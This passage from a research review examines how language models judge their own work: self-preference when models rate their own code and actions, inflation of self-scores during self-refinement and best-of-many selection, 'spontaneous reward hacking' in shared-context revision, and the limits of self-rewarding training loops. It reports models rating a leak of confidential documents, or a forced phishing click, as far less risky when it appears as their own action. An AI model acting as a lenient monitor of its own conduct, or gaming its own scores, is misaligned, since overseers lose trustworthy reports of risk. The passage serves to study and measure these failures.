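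Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches without this loss, even when they appeared in its own turn. This comparison doesn't prove by itself that authorship matters, because it changes the judge as well as the relationship between judge and writer. Khullar and colleagues therefore had the models judge one another's patches and measured how much each judge's ratings changed when the patch moved from a fresh context to the judge's own turn. Ratings increased mostly when the judge and writer were the same model. They found the same pattern when models rated the security risks of code and the harmfulness of short stories about moral dilemmas.

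Surprisingly, the models became much more lenient only when they judged their own code in their own turn. Their leniency changed little when another model's code appeared in that position or when they judged their own code in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models somehow recognize their own answers, although the experiment doesn't show how. Familiar text outside a model's own turn may not be enough for recognition, or the model may notice that text in its own turn isn't something it would have written.

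The effect can be large in individual cases. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times more common than reversals in the other direction.

Telling the judge who wrote the code had much less effect. The researchers also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before rating the code's risks, and the bias neither rose nor fell consistently. Where longer reasoning did weaken the bias, they suspect this was because it separated the model's rating from its original answer.

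This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but the tasks differ. Tsui's reasoning models could find an error before finishing a reply, and their training contains many examples of doing so. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate finished work, which such training may not cover.

#### Exceptions and limits

Position can also affect how a model rates work that isn't its own. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 prepared situations in which a model operates a computer, about half of them involving scam emails. The models rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own turn, although they hadn't chosen it. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it than when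 they judged the click in isolation.

In another off-policy test, the models rated the harmfulness of essays that they hadn't written. According to the paper's text, presenting the essays as the models' own shifted ratings in their favor more often than against them. But in the paper's ranking of average shifts, only three of ten models became more lenient, by at most 0.74 points. The other seven became stricter, and Gemma 3 27B rated the essays 2.42 points more harshly. Both could be true if the unfavorable shifts were fewer but larger. Either way, the effect of placing a text in the model's turn varied in size and direction across models.

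Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts are simple. They didn't test long sessions in which an agent takes many actions, and they had few cases in which a model behaved badly without prompting. Their results are strong evidence that position matters when models judge their own code, but weaker evidence of how often this leads to harm in practice.

### Objections from readers

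One reader of the study asked how much of the effect comes from the rated text appearing twice, and how much from the steps that led the model to write it. If a model writes a patch and the user pastes it back for rating, the second copy is highly predictable, and that familiarity might raise its score.

Repetition probably isn't the main cause. In the paper's prompt for the previous-turn format, the user asks for a rating of "the above patch" without pasting it again. Repetition would also affect ratings of another model's patch in the same position, and those barely changed. The study can't fully separate authorship from how well a patch fits the conversation so far, because a model's own patch and another model's patch differ in both. A useful test would have the model write a patch in one conversation, then insert that patch into the model's turn in another conversation, where a different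 request led up to it.

Gabriel Wu, who works on a method called confessions, in which a model reports on its own behavior after answering, asked whether a model is more lenient toward itself than toward others. He pointed out that a simple comparison of ratings could mislead, because one model's actions may really be more suspicious than another's. His solution compares two averages for each pair of models, M and N:

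- M's suspicion of N's actions and N's suspicion of M's actions
- M's suspicion of its own actions and N's suspicion of its own actions

Suppose two models rate each other's work and their own, and we average the ratings they give each other and the ratings they give themselves separately. Each model appears once as judge and once as writer in both averages, so a strict judge or a careless writer affects them equally. If the models give each other suspicion ratings of 6 and 4 but give themselves 3 and 3, the averages are 5 and 3, which suggests that they favor themselves by 2 points.

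Khullar and colleagues answered with ratings for every pair of judge and writer. Models were hardly more lenient toward their own code than toward others' code in a fresh context, but they were more lenient toward their own in the previous-turn format. Wu accepted this as a straightforward yes for the format that confessions use and said he was somewhat surprised.

He was also puzzled that the correctness ratings differed so little between writers. Almost every judge rated GPT-5's patches lower overall than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, which suggests that the average ratings aren't a reliable measure of quality. These averages are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99, although a judge could rank GPT-5's patches well against one another and still compare writers badly. They are a reason not to treat the 0.99 as typical of how well models judge code.

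### When the prompt names the author

The August 2026 study of story ingredients reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about explicit statements of authorship. After the blind test, the researchers chose 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had rated almost equally. The judge then rated each selection again, this time with a label describing it as "your own" or as from "another language model". Half of these labels were false.

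The judges rated the same selection 0.43 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 when it was labeled as their own. Whether they had actually made it had no significant effect. Selections labeled "self" averaged 4.92 when the judges had made them and 4.91 when they hadn't.

Because the researchers had blind ratings for the same selections, they could also see whether the judges were raising one score or lowering the other:

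| Judge | Change with "self" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges raised the scores of work labeled as their own and lowered the scores of work labeled as another model's. Most of these six lowered the other models' scores by more than they raised their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their own scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered the others', and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. A study that compared only the "self" and "other" labels would report all of these patterns as the same bias, even though GPT-5.5 doesn't overrate work labeled as its own.

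The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten to make their styles more alike. The "self" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It also raised the ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered the rating for feasibility by about 0.1 points. The lower feasibility rating suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring itself, since that would have raised every rating.

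*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* and Khullar and colleagues may have measured effects of similar size, although their conclusions differ. The first study's shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 covers about 7% of the range. The shift of half a point or less that Khullar and colleagues found on a scale from 0 to 10 covers at most 5%, and their shift for research proposals covers only about 2%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of position. *Self- and Other-Labels* reports it as significant because its thousands of ratings show a consistent direction.

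A label can also influence the judge more in some tasks than in others. No set of story ingredients is correct, so a judge has little besides the label to decide a close case. Code either contains a flaw or doesn't, and a judge that finds the flaw has a reason to ignore the label. The studies also used different models, with newer judges in the later study.

The label and the position probably affect ratings for different reasons. The label changed ratings equally whether or not it was true, so the judge didn't need to recognize its own writing. In code, the position effect appeared mainly when the model had actually written the text. Neither study varied both label and position with the same judges and texts, which would show whether the effects add up or one replaces the other. For now, developers have reason to avoid both, and to be more concerned about position when the model checks code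 or risky actions.

### When one model writes every candidate

In a self-rewarding loop, only differences between a model's own answers can affect which one it chooses, so only some causes of self-favoring can matter.

When a model compares its own answers, any bonus for recognizing its own work mostly cancels out, because every answer gets it. Some answers may be more recognizable than others, though, and the most characteristic one could get a larger bonus. Recognition would then work much like familiarity.

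Labels cancel out too, because they are the same for every answer, unless a loop compares answers with different histories, for example by presenting one as the model's earlier attempt and another as a new proposal. Position matters mainly if the judge rates the answers in its own turn instead of in a fresh prompt. The bonus then doesn't cancel, because it is larger for wrong answers, and a wrong answer can catch up with a correct one, as in the AUROC example.

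A preference for familiar wording can operate fully when a model judges only its own answers, because its answers to one request differ in perplexity. The judge doesn't need to know who wrote them. Like the length bonus described earlier, a bonus for typical wording can make a typical answer beat a slightly better but unusual one. Training then makes typical answers more probable, which lowers their perplexity for the next version of the judge. Wataoka and colleagues measured this preference in pairwise comparisons by older models, so its size in current training loops is uncertain.

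A model can also overrate its own work because it judges with the same false beliefs it writes with. Suppose a model believes a false rule of grammar, and three of its four answers apply the rule while the fourth happens to avoid it. When the model judges the answers, it marks the fourth down, so the correct answer becomes the rejected half of the preference pair. Training on that pair strengthens the false belief. The model's self-scores then exceed external scores by more than before, although it hasn't favored its own work over anyone else's.

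## Repeated self-revision and choosing the best of many drafts

A model can increasingly overrate its own work without any training if it repeatedly revises an answer, or writes several answers, and keeps the version it scores highest. Its weights don't change, so it scores the last version by the same standards as the first. But keeping the highest-scoring version favors answers whose faults the model misses, so self-scores can rise while quality stays the same.

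### Ten rounds of revision

In 2024, Xu and colleagues were the first to measure this growth systematically. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. Each model wrote an answer and then went through ten rounds of the self-refinement described earlier, in which a revision replaces the current answer only if the model scores it higher.

All six models translated 100 sentences into English from each of four languages: Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The researchers also report results for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini on two other tasks, writing a text that includes about 30 given words and solving 100 competition mathematics problems. In translation, the model lists the errors it finds, and the self-score is calculated from that list. Each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. If the model lists no errors, the translation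 gets a perfect 0, even if the model missed some.

Most of the external scores came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human-written one. For each of three models, the graduate student mentioned earlier graded 50 Yoruba translations from before the revisions and 50 from after them.

| Model | Human score, before → after | Self-score, before → after | Score inflation, before → after | Distance skewness, before → after |
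|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 | 0.452 → 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 | 0.803 → 0.885 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 | 0.455 → 0.766 |

Almost all of the growth in inflation came from the self-scores, which the acceptance rule prevents from falling. GPT-3.5's inflation grew least because its self-scores were already close to the maximum. Gemini's reported starting inflation of 9.62 points doesn't match the 8.38-point difference between its two averages, but its inflation grew by at least 8 points either way. The student who graded the 50 sentences could have missed a small change in quality, but BLEURT also showed no real improvement, and the student's averages moved by at most a point while GPT-4's and Gemini's self-scores rose by 6 to 8 points.

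The last column measures how lopsided the judge's errors are. If *x* stands for the difference between a self-score and the external score, then:

distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) ÷ (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

Both sums run over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If three differences are 3, 0 and −3, both sums are 24 and the skewness is 0, because the errors balance. If they are 3, 0 and 3, the sums are 12 and 36 and the skewness is 0.67. The skewness is also above 0 when a few large overestimates and many small underestimates average out to zero. It doesn't measure the size of the errors, though, so a judge that overrates every answer by a tenth of a point has the maximum skewness of 1.

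One sentence in the study shows how the self-score can rise without any improvement. The Yoruba original is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. In GPT-4's first translation, four rats without diabetes developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. In the first revision, the rats were "healthy" and "he added" became "he clarified". The human score fell to −12, while the self-score rose to −10. In the second revision, the rats were "non-diabetic" again and the speaker "elaborated". GPT-4 found no errors and scored it 0, but the human score was back at −11. No later version could replace this one, because 0 is the highest possible score.

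Revision made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, but no more accurate, according to a separate automatic metric. In the writing task, GPT-3.5 included all the required words in about 2% of its texts at first and about 20% by the fifth round. Its self-scores rose much faster over those rounds, and the real gains then stopped. GPT-4 started at about 40% and overrated its early texts more than the other two models did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its texts missing fewer words, which made the omissions harder to spot. Self-scores also became more inflated in mathematics.

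#### Style, outside feedback and model size

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models give higher scores to text in their own style. A separate translation system translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4 and Gemini scored the results lower than BLEURT did. The researchers then had each of the three models in the test paraphrase the translations. BLEURT's scores fell, but all three models' scores rose relative to BLEURT's. This is the study's best evidence that models favor their own wording. But a fluent paraphrase by any model might hide translation errors, and the researchers didn't have the models judge one another's paraphrases.

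In another experiment, the error lists came from InstructScore, a model that can read the correct translation. It marked each error's location, type and severity without supplying the correction. All three models then produced better translations according to BLEURT, and the inflation was much smaller. GPT-4's translation about the rats improved from −11 to −2 and then −1 on the human scale, with the mice and their age finally correct, so GPT-4 could fix the sentence once it knew where the errors were. The experiment doesn't show that a different judge is fairer, because this judge also had the correct translation.

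Larger models inflated their scores less. When Llama 2 models rated their own translations, the 70-billion-parameter version's inflation stopped growing after the fifth round, while that of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept growing. Roytburg and colleagues found more self-preference in larger models, but the two findings can both be true because the measures differ. A better judge makes fewer errors overall, which reduces inflation, but the errors that remain can still favor its own work.

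### Why the draft with the top score is overrated

Xu and colleagues then imitated the selection step of a self-rewarding loop without training the models. Each model wrote *k* translations of a Yoruba sentence and scored them, and the researchers measured the inflation for the translation with the highest self-score.

| Score inflation of the chosen draft | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts | 16 drafts | 32 drafts |
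|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.75 | 14.1 | 19.8 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| Mixtral | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 14.8 | 16.1 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 18.5 |

Xu and colleagues see this as a bias that selection amplifies and that training could increase further. But any judge that makes mistakes would produce such a rise, even without favoring itself, because the draft it scores highest is likely to be both good and overrated.

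To calculate the size of this effect, let a draft's score be its true quality plus the judge's error. Suppose that quality and error vary independently from draft to draft and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The error averages zero, so the judge is fair overall. The standard deviation of the scores is:

σ_s = √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

The highest of *k* scores is on average σ_s × M_k above the mean. Here M_k is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is 1.03 for four draws and 2.07 for 32. Quality and error contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances:

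expected error of the chosen draft = (σ_e² ÷ σ_s) × M_k

expected gain in true quality = (σ_q² ÷ σ_s) × M_k

Suppose the drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points. The next table compares an accurate judge with an inaccurate one.

| Judge | Drafts | Gain in true quality | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error (σ_e = 1) | 4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Small error (σ_e = 1) | 32 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
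| Large error (σ_e = 4) | 4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Large error (σ_e = 4) | 32 | 3.7 | 6.6 |

With a single draft, both judges have zero inflation. With 32 drafts, the inaccurate judge overrates its choice by 6.6 points without favoring anyone. The chosen draft is still 3.7 points better than an average one, so growing inflation doesn't mean selection makes the answers worse. Xu and colleagues report the gap in this experiment but not the drafts' external scores, so their results don't show whether quality rose.

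The formula fits Llama 2's results fairly well. Llama 2's inflation grew by about 12 points between one draft and 32, which a judge with constant leniency would produce if σ_e² ÷ σ_s were 5.9. That requires an error of at least 5.9 points, which is plausible for a weak judge when one major mistake deducts 5. The formula then predicts an inflation of 14.8 points for four drafts, compared with the 14.1 that Xu and colleagues measured. For eight and 16 drafts, it predicts less inflation than they measured. The measured inflation also levels off sooner than the formula predicts, probably because once one draft scores 0, more drafts can't raise the top score. Selection can't explain the 8.75 points of inflation for a single draft, since the model had nothing to choose from.

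Showing favoritism would require a second judge, unrelated to the writer but about equally accurate, to choose among the same drafts. If that judge's inflation grew just as much, selection would explain the growth. Having the same model score its chosen draft again would also help, because a fresh score removes the luck of the first one but keeps any consistent preference, which is the part that training would reinforce.

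#### The same effect without a self-judge

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect with a scoring method that could not favor any author. Small Qwen models rewrote their own task instructions, and a program scored each version by the share of test questions the model then answered correctly. A new version replaced the current one if it scored higher. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

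A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, its loops showed gains of 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Hu and Tang also calculate what happens when a loop accepts only revisions that appear better. Suppose a revision makes an answer 2 points worse, and the judge's error in comparing the two versions has a standard deviation of 2 points. The loop will accept the revision about 16% of the time. By their formula, the accepted revisions will look about 1 point better on average, although each is 2 points worse. A lucky score can also make the loop reject real improvements, because later versions have to beat that score. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this but didn't isolate the cause.

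#### How much a judge gains by choosing

A perfect judge would gain σ_q × M_k by choosing the best draft, so a real judge captures σ_q ÷ σ_s of that gain. This ratio is also the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge that chose among four answers to each of 5,000 requests. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. The formula predicts that the judge would capture 27% of the possible improvement, and it captured 21%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, because the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

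Judges can also be less accurate when they choose from more candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents and found that they were less accurate at picking a sound piece of work when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with only one. Each additional flawed candidate is another one the judge might overrate.

### When the writer and the judge share a conversation

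In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) kept every revision, whatever its score, so selection can't explain their results. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then rewrote it under a different prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as both judge and author.

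They compared the judge's scores with those from two other sources. Three people graded each version, and no one saw more than one version from the same series. A second copy of the model graded each version using the same rubric but without seeing the conversation.

GPT-3.5's scores as judge rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The scores from the copy that didn't see the conversation stayed close to the human scores. Both copies had the same weights and read the same essays, so a general preference for the model's own style can't explain why only one of them inflated its scores, and something in the conversation must have contributed.

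Pan and colleagues then varied how much of the history each role could see. When the author and judge both saw one previous round, the judge's scores moved away from the human scores, and they moved further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The evidence for this is limited, because each setting had only 23 series of essays and a gap may still exist even if it isn't significant. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays rose as well.

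One series from GPT-3.5 suggests another possible cause. The judge had asked for more reflection on how the experience shaped the writer's leadership, and the author added two general sentences to the end of the essay, including the phrase "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The judge praised the reflection and raised its score for depth from 7 to 9. It may have raised the score because the author followed its advice, which a judge without the conversation wouldn't know about. The next version appears to be identical, but its score for depth fell from 9 to 8 and its score for detail from 9 to 7, so part of any single change in score is noise.

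The human scores rose steadily with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. For the other criteria, such as depth and style, the human scores levelled off or fell.

### When revision makes right answers wrong

Xu and colleagues' models rated their own answers too highly, but models can also change their answers too readily. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, up to twice. A revision did not have to score higher than the answer it replaced.

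| Model | School math, first answer | School math, after two reviews | Common-sense questions, first answer | Common-sense questions, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

On school math, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some of the losses are explained by how the review was requested. One prompt was to find problems with the answer, which implies that there are some. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to check whether its answer was correct, its accuracy after two reviews was within half a point of its initial accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge their own reasoning. Depending on the prompt, that weakness can make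 a model too satisfied with its answers or too doubtful of them, so failed self-correction alone isn't evidence of a self-favoring bias.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues traced these to problems in the experiments. Some methods used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions from 75.8% to 89.7%, because the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Other studies left part of the task out of the first prompt and included it in the request for a revision. In a type of writing task that Xu and colleagues also used, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the required words when given a clearer first prompt, and self-correction then reduced this to 75.1%.

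Comparisons can also be unfair because revision takes more computing than a single answer. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another on school math problems, they got 83.0% accuracy using nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, still found no study of revision for qualities other than correctness that gave revision and the method it was compared with the same amount of computing.

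### Results from newer models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items on average, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. Models could revise up to four times and decided for themselves when to stop.

| Share of answers that pass | First answer | After revising without help | After revising with a list of failed items |
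|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The high scores in the last column are unsurprising, since a list of failed items reveals much of the answer. In a more informative test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the full checklist without being told which items its answer had failed, and its pass rate reached 75.8%. Apparently, the model could check its work against explicit criteria, and its main difficulty had been working out what those criteria were.

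Most models stopped revising after the third or fourth version, although most of their answers still failed. Stopping implies that a model judged its answer good enough, so these models overrated their work, at least by the checklist's standard. But this could be a shared blind spot rather than favoritism. DeepSeek-R1 showed some evidence of a more specific problem, as its reasoning was about 70% shorter in later rounds than in the first. In one example, it spent the third round confirming that its earlier solution was consistent, without trying another approach.

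Results differed between fields and between kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems from revising without help, while most models gained little in science and mathematics. *FinLFQA* (2025) found that self-feedback worsened every tested model's long answers to financial questions. In contrast, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of a range of open models, which often corrected them before finishing their answers. This is more favorable than Tsui's result on errors in a model's own reply, but the errors planted in the two studies may differ in how easy they are to notice. Neither study had the models score their finished answers, so a model that corrects itself while reasoning could still overrate its final answer.

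## Self-scores against external scores over successive training rounds

When a model trains on its own judgments, both its answers and its judging change from round to round. Whether its self-scores then diverge from external scores depends on what the model rewards when it judges.

### A loop that rewards its most likely answer

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why self-rewarding loops improve models instead of ruining them. The model in their theory doesn't write a grade. Its reward for an answer *y* is the log-probability that it already gives that answer:

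reward(y) = log p_t(y)

Here p_t is the model at the start of round *t*. Training then looks for the new model *p* that maximizes:

(average reward of p's answers) − (1/β) × KL(p, p_t)

KL is a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β lets the model move further, whereas in the DPO formula a larger β keeps it closer to the old probabilities.

The best new model follows in three steps:

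1. Written as a sum over all possible answers, the quantity to maximize is Σ p(y) × [log p_t(y) − (1/β) log(p(y) ÷ p_t(y))].
2. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the derivative is the same constant for every answer: log p_t(y) − (1/β) × [log p(y) − log p_t(y) + 1] = constant.
3. Solving for log p(y) gives (1 + β) × log p_t(y), plus a constant.

Each round therefore raises every probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

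p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)^(1+β) ÷ (sum of p_t^(1+β) over all answers)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the first round, squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31.

| After round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Average self-score (log-probability) |
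|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

The self-score improves in every round while accuracy falls from 40% to 4%. If accuracy had started at 60%, the self-scores would have been the same, but accuracy would have risen to 96%.

A real model faces a mixture of such questions. If the right answer starts with probability 0.6 on 70% of questions and 0.4 on the other 30%, accuracy is 54% at first and 68.5% after three rounds. Self-scores and accuracy rise together, even though the model gets worse on the 30%. Accuracy cannot pass 70%, the share of questions on which the model already favored the right answer. Always taking the starting model's most likely answer would reach the same 70% without any training.

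### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem limits how often the final model is still unsure. It concerns the share of requests on which the model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, after *T* rounds this share is at most about:

1 ÷ (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here *n* is the number of answer pairs per round, and γ is the smallest lead in log-probability that the likeliest answer ever has over the second-likeliest. *c* is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its likeliest answer on any request. κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the probability that the starting model gives its likeliest answer, so it is higher when that model is less sure.

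Each extra round divides the term containing κ₀ by the same factor, about 4.6 if *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.04. The influence of the starting model therefore shrinks exponentially, and Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding "robustly overcomes poor initialization". Here, a poorly initialized model is one that is unsure, not one that is mistaken. The formula contains no term for the right answer, and the researchers write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem guarantees internal consistency, which improves answers only where the model's favorite is right. Fu and colleagues also describe the loop as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases, but the two-answer example shows that it doesn't protect against a bias toward a wrong answer.

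The result is also weaker than it looks, even under its own assumptions. Because *c* also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the shrinking term is never larger than the permanent one. With *c* at 0.04 and κ₀ at its limit of 25, the bracket is 10 after one round, 6.1 after two and 5.2 after three. Further rounds can't take it below 5, half its value after one round.

For long answers, the bound rules out nothing. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9 throughout a 100-token answer, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs per round, the permanent term alone then gives an upper bound of 1.9 on the share of unsure requests, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Dividing by γ and δ, which will usually both be below 1, raises the bound further. The theorem is more informative about short answers, where one candidate can hold much of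 the probability.

The paper also uses β inconsistently. The objective above leads to the power 1 + β, but the proof uses 1 + 1/β. The two agree at β = 1, the value in the example. The theorem requires β to be no larger than roughly 1/√n, so for 10,000 pairs the proof's formula gives a power of at least about 101. Such a loop would move almost all the probability to the favorite in a single round, so the theorem describes a much more abrupt change than the DPO rounds that developers run.

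### How a prompted judge differs

A model that would write a wrong answer 60% of the time may still notice the mistake when a prompt asks it to grade that answer. Putting a judge's score in place of the log-probability changes the update:

p_{t+1}(y) is proportional to p_t(y) × exp(β × score(y))

If the judge scores the right answer one point higher than the wrong one and β is 1, the wrong answer's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07 over three rounds. If the judge scores the wrong answer one point higher, its probability rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. The result now depends on the judge's preference, and the starting probabilities only affect how many rounds it takes to get there.

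The log-probability reward scores an answer only by how familiar it is to the model, which builds in the preference for predictable text that Wataoka and colleagues measured. It also penalizes length, since each extra token lowers the answer's log-probability, whereas prompted judges often favor longer answers. Log-probabilities also avoid the random variation and ceiling of a prompted judge's scores. Fu and colleagues defend their simplification by citing work in which raw log-probabilities beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Their theorem still has little bearing on a loop like Yuan and colleagues', whose judge could be better or worse than the model's own first guess.

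### Gains that fade in small models

Yuan and colleagues stopped after the third version of their model, which was still improving on chat requests. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran a similar loop for longer on smaller models, versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. They started from about 3,400 human-written examples and used 21,000 requests, many from the training portions of science, common-sense and mathematics benchmarks. Each model wrote five answers to each request, compared with four in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

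Small models judge badly when prompted, so Wang and colleagues mainly used what they call the intrinsic reward:

reward(y) = log p_t(y) − log p_0(y)

The reward is the increase in an answer's log-probability since the starting model, p_0. Suppose one answer went from −45 to −40 and another from −32 to −30. The first gets a reward of 5 and the second a reward of 2, although the second is still far more probable. This formula comes from DPO, which uses it implicitly. A training loop that uses this reward tends to continue in whatever direction earlier training took, even if that direction was wrong.

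The table shows the average accuracy of each Llama 3 version on five benchmarks. M1 is the model before any self-rewarding.

| Version | Plain self-rewarding | With CREAM's regularizer | External reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| M2 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| M3 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| M4 | 79.3% | 83.7% | Not run |
| M5 | 75.6% | 83.1% | Not run |
| M6 | 68.6% | 82.7% | Not run |

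Plain self-rewarding helped for one round, then increasingly hurt performance. Mathematics declined most, with accuracy on the school problems falling from 78.4% to 59.3% by M6. Llama 2 never improved, falling from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%. With an external reward model that could also use the benchmarks' correct labels, Llama 2 reached 59.4%. The weak model could therefore learn from this kind of training if a better-informed judge chose the pairs.

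The contrast between the two models fits the two-answer example, in which a loop can only sharpen what the model already gets right. But Llama 3's mathematics score fell even under the external reward model, from 80.8% to 76.0% between M2 and M3, so some of the decline in these experiments probably comes from repeated training itself.

#### The proposed cause and the regularizer

Wang and colleagues suspect that the loop accumulates bias because it forces the model to pick a winner between answers of nearly equal quality. DPO then treats a nearly arbitrary choice as a firm preference, which the next version of the model inherits. The experiments show accuracy falling and rankings becoming unreliable, but they don't isolate overconfident labels as the cause.

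Their remedy has two successive versions of the model rank the same five answers. If the versions agree on most pairs of answers, the labels are more likely to mean something. The consistency rate *C* comes from the number of pairs ranked in the same order:

C = (τ + 1) ÷ 2

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ (all pairs)

Five answers form ten pairs. If the two versions agree on nine, τ is 0.8 and *C* is 0.9. Training then uses a mixture of two losses:

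loss = C × DPO(best preferred) + (1 − C) × DPO(worst preferred)

With *C* at 0.9, the mixture is smallest when the model prefers the best answer with probability 0.9. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability toward 1. The regularizer therefore limits how strongly each round can make the model prefer the best answer over the other.

CREAM worked better than simpler alternatives. At M3, Llama 3 averaged 83.4% with the measured consistency rate, 81.3% with a rate fixed by hand and 81.8% with a general penalty on large changes. Llama 2 averaged 50.5%, only about a point above where it started but ten points above plain self-rewarding. Successive versions also ranked answers more alike under CREAM. Between M2 and M3, τ averaged 0.84, compared with −0.08 under plain self-rewarding.

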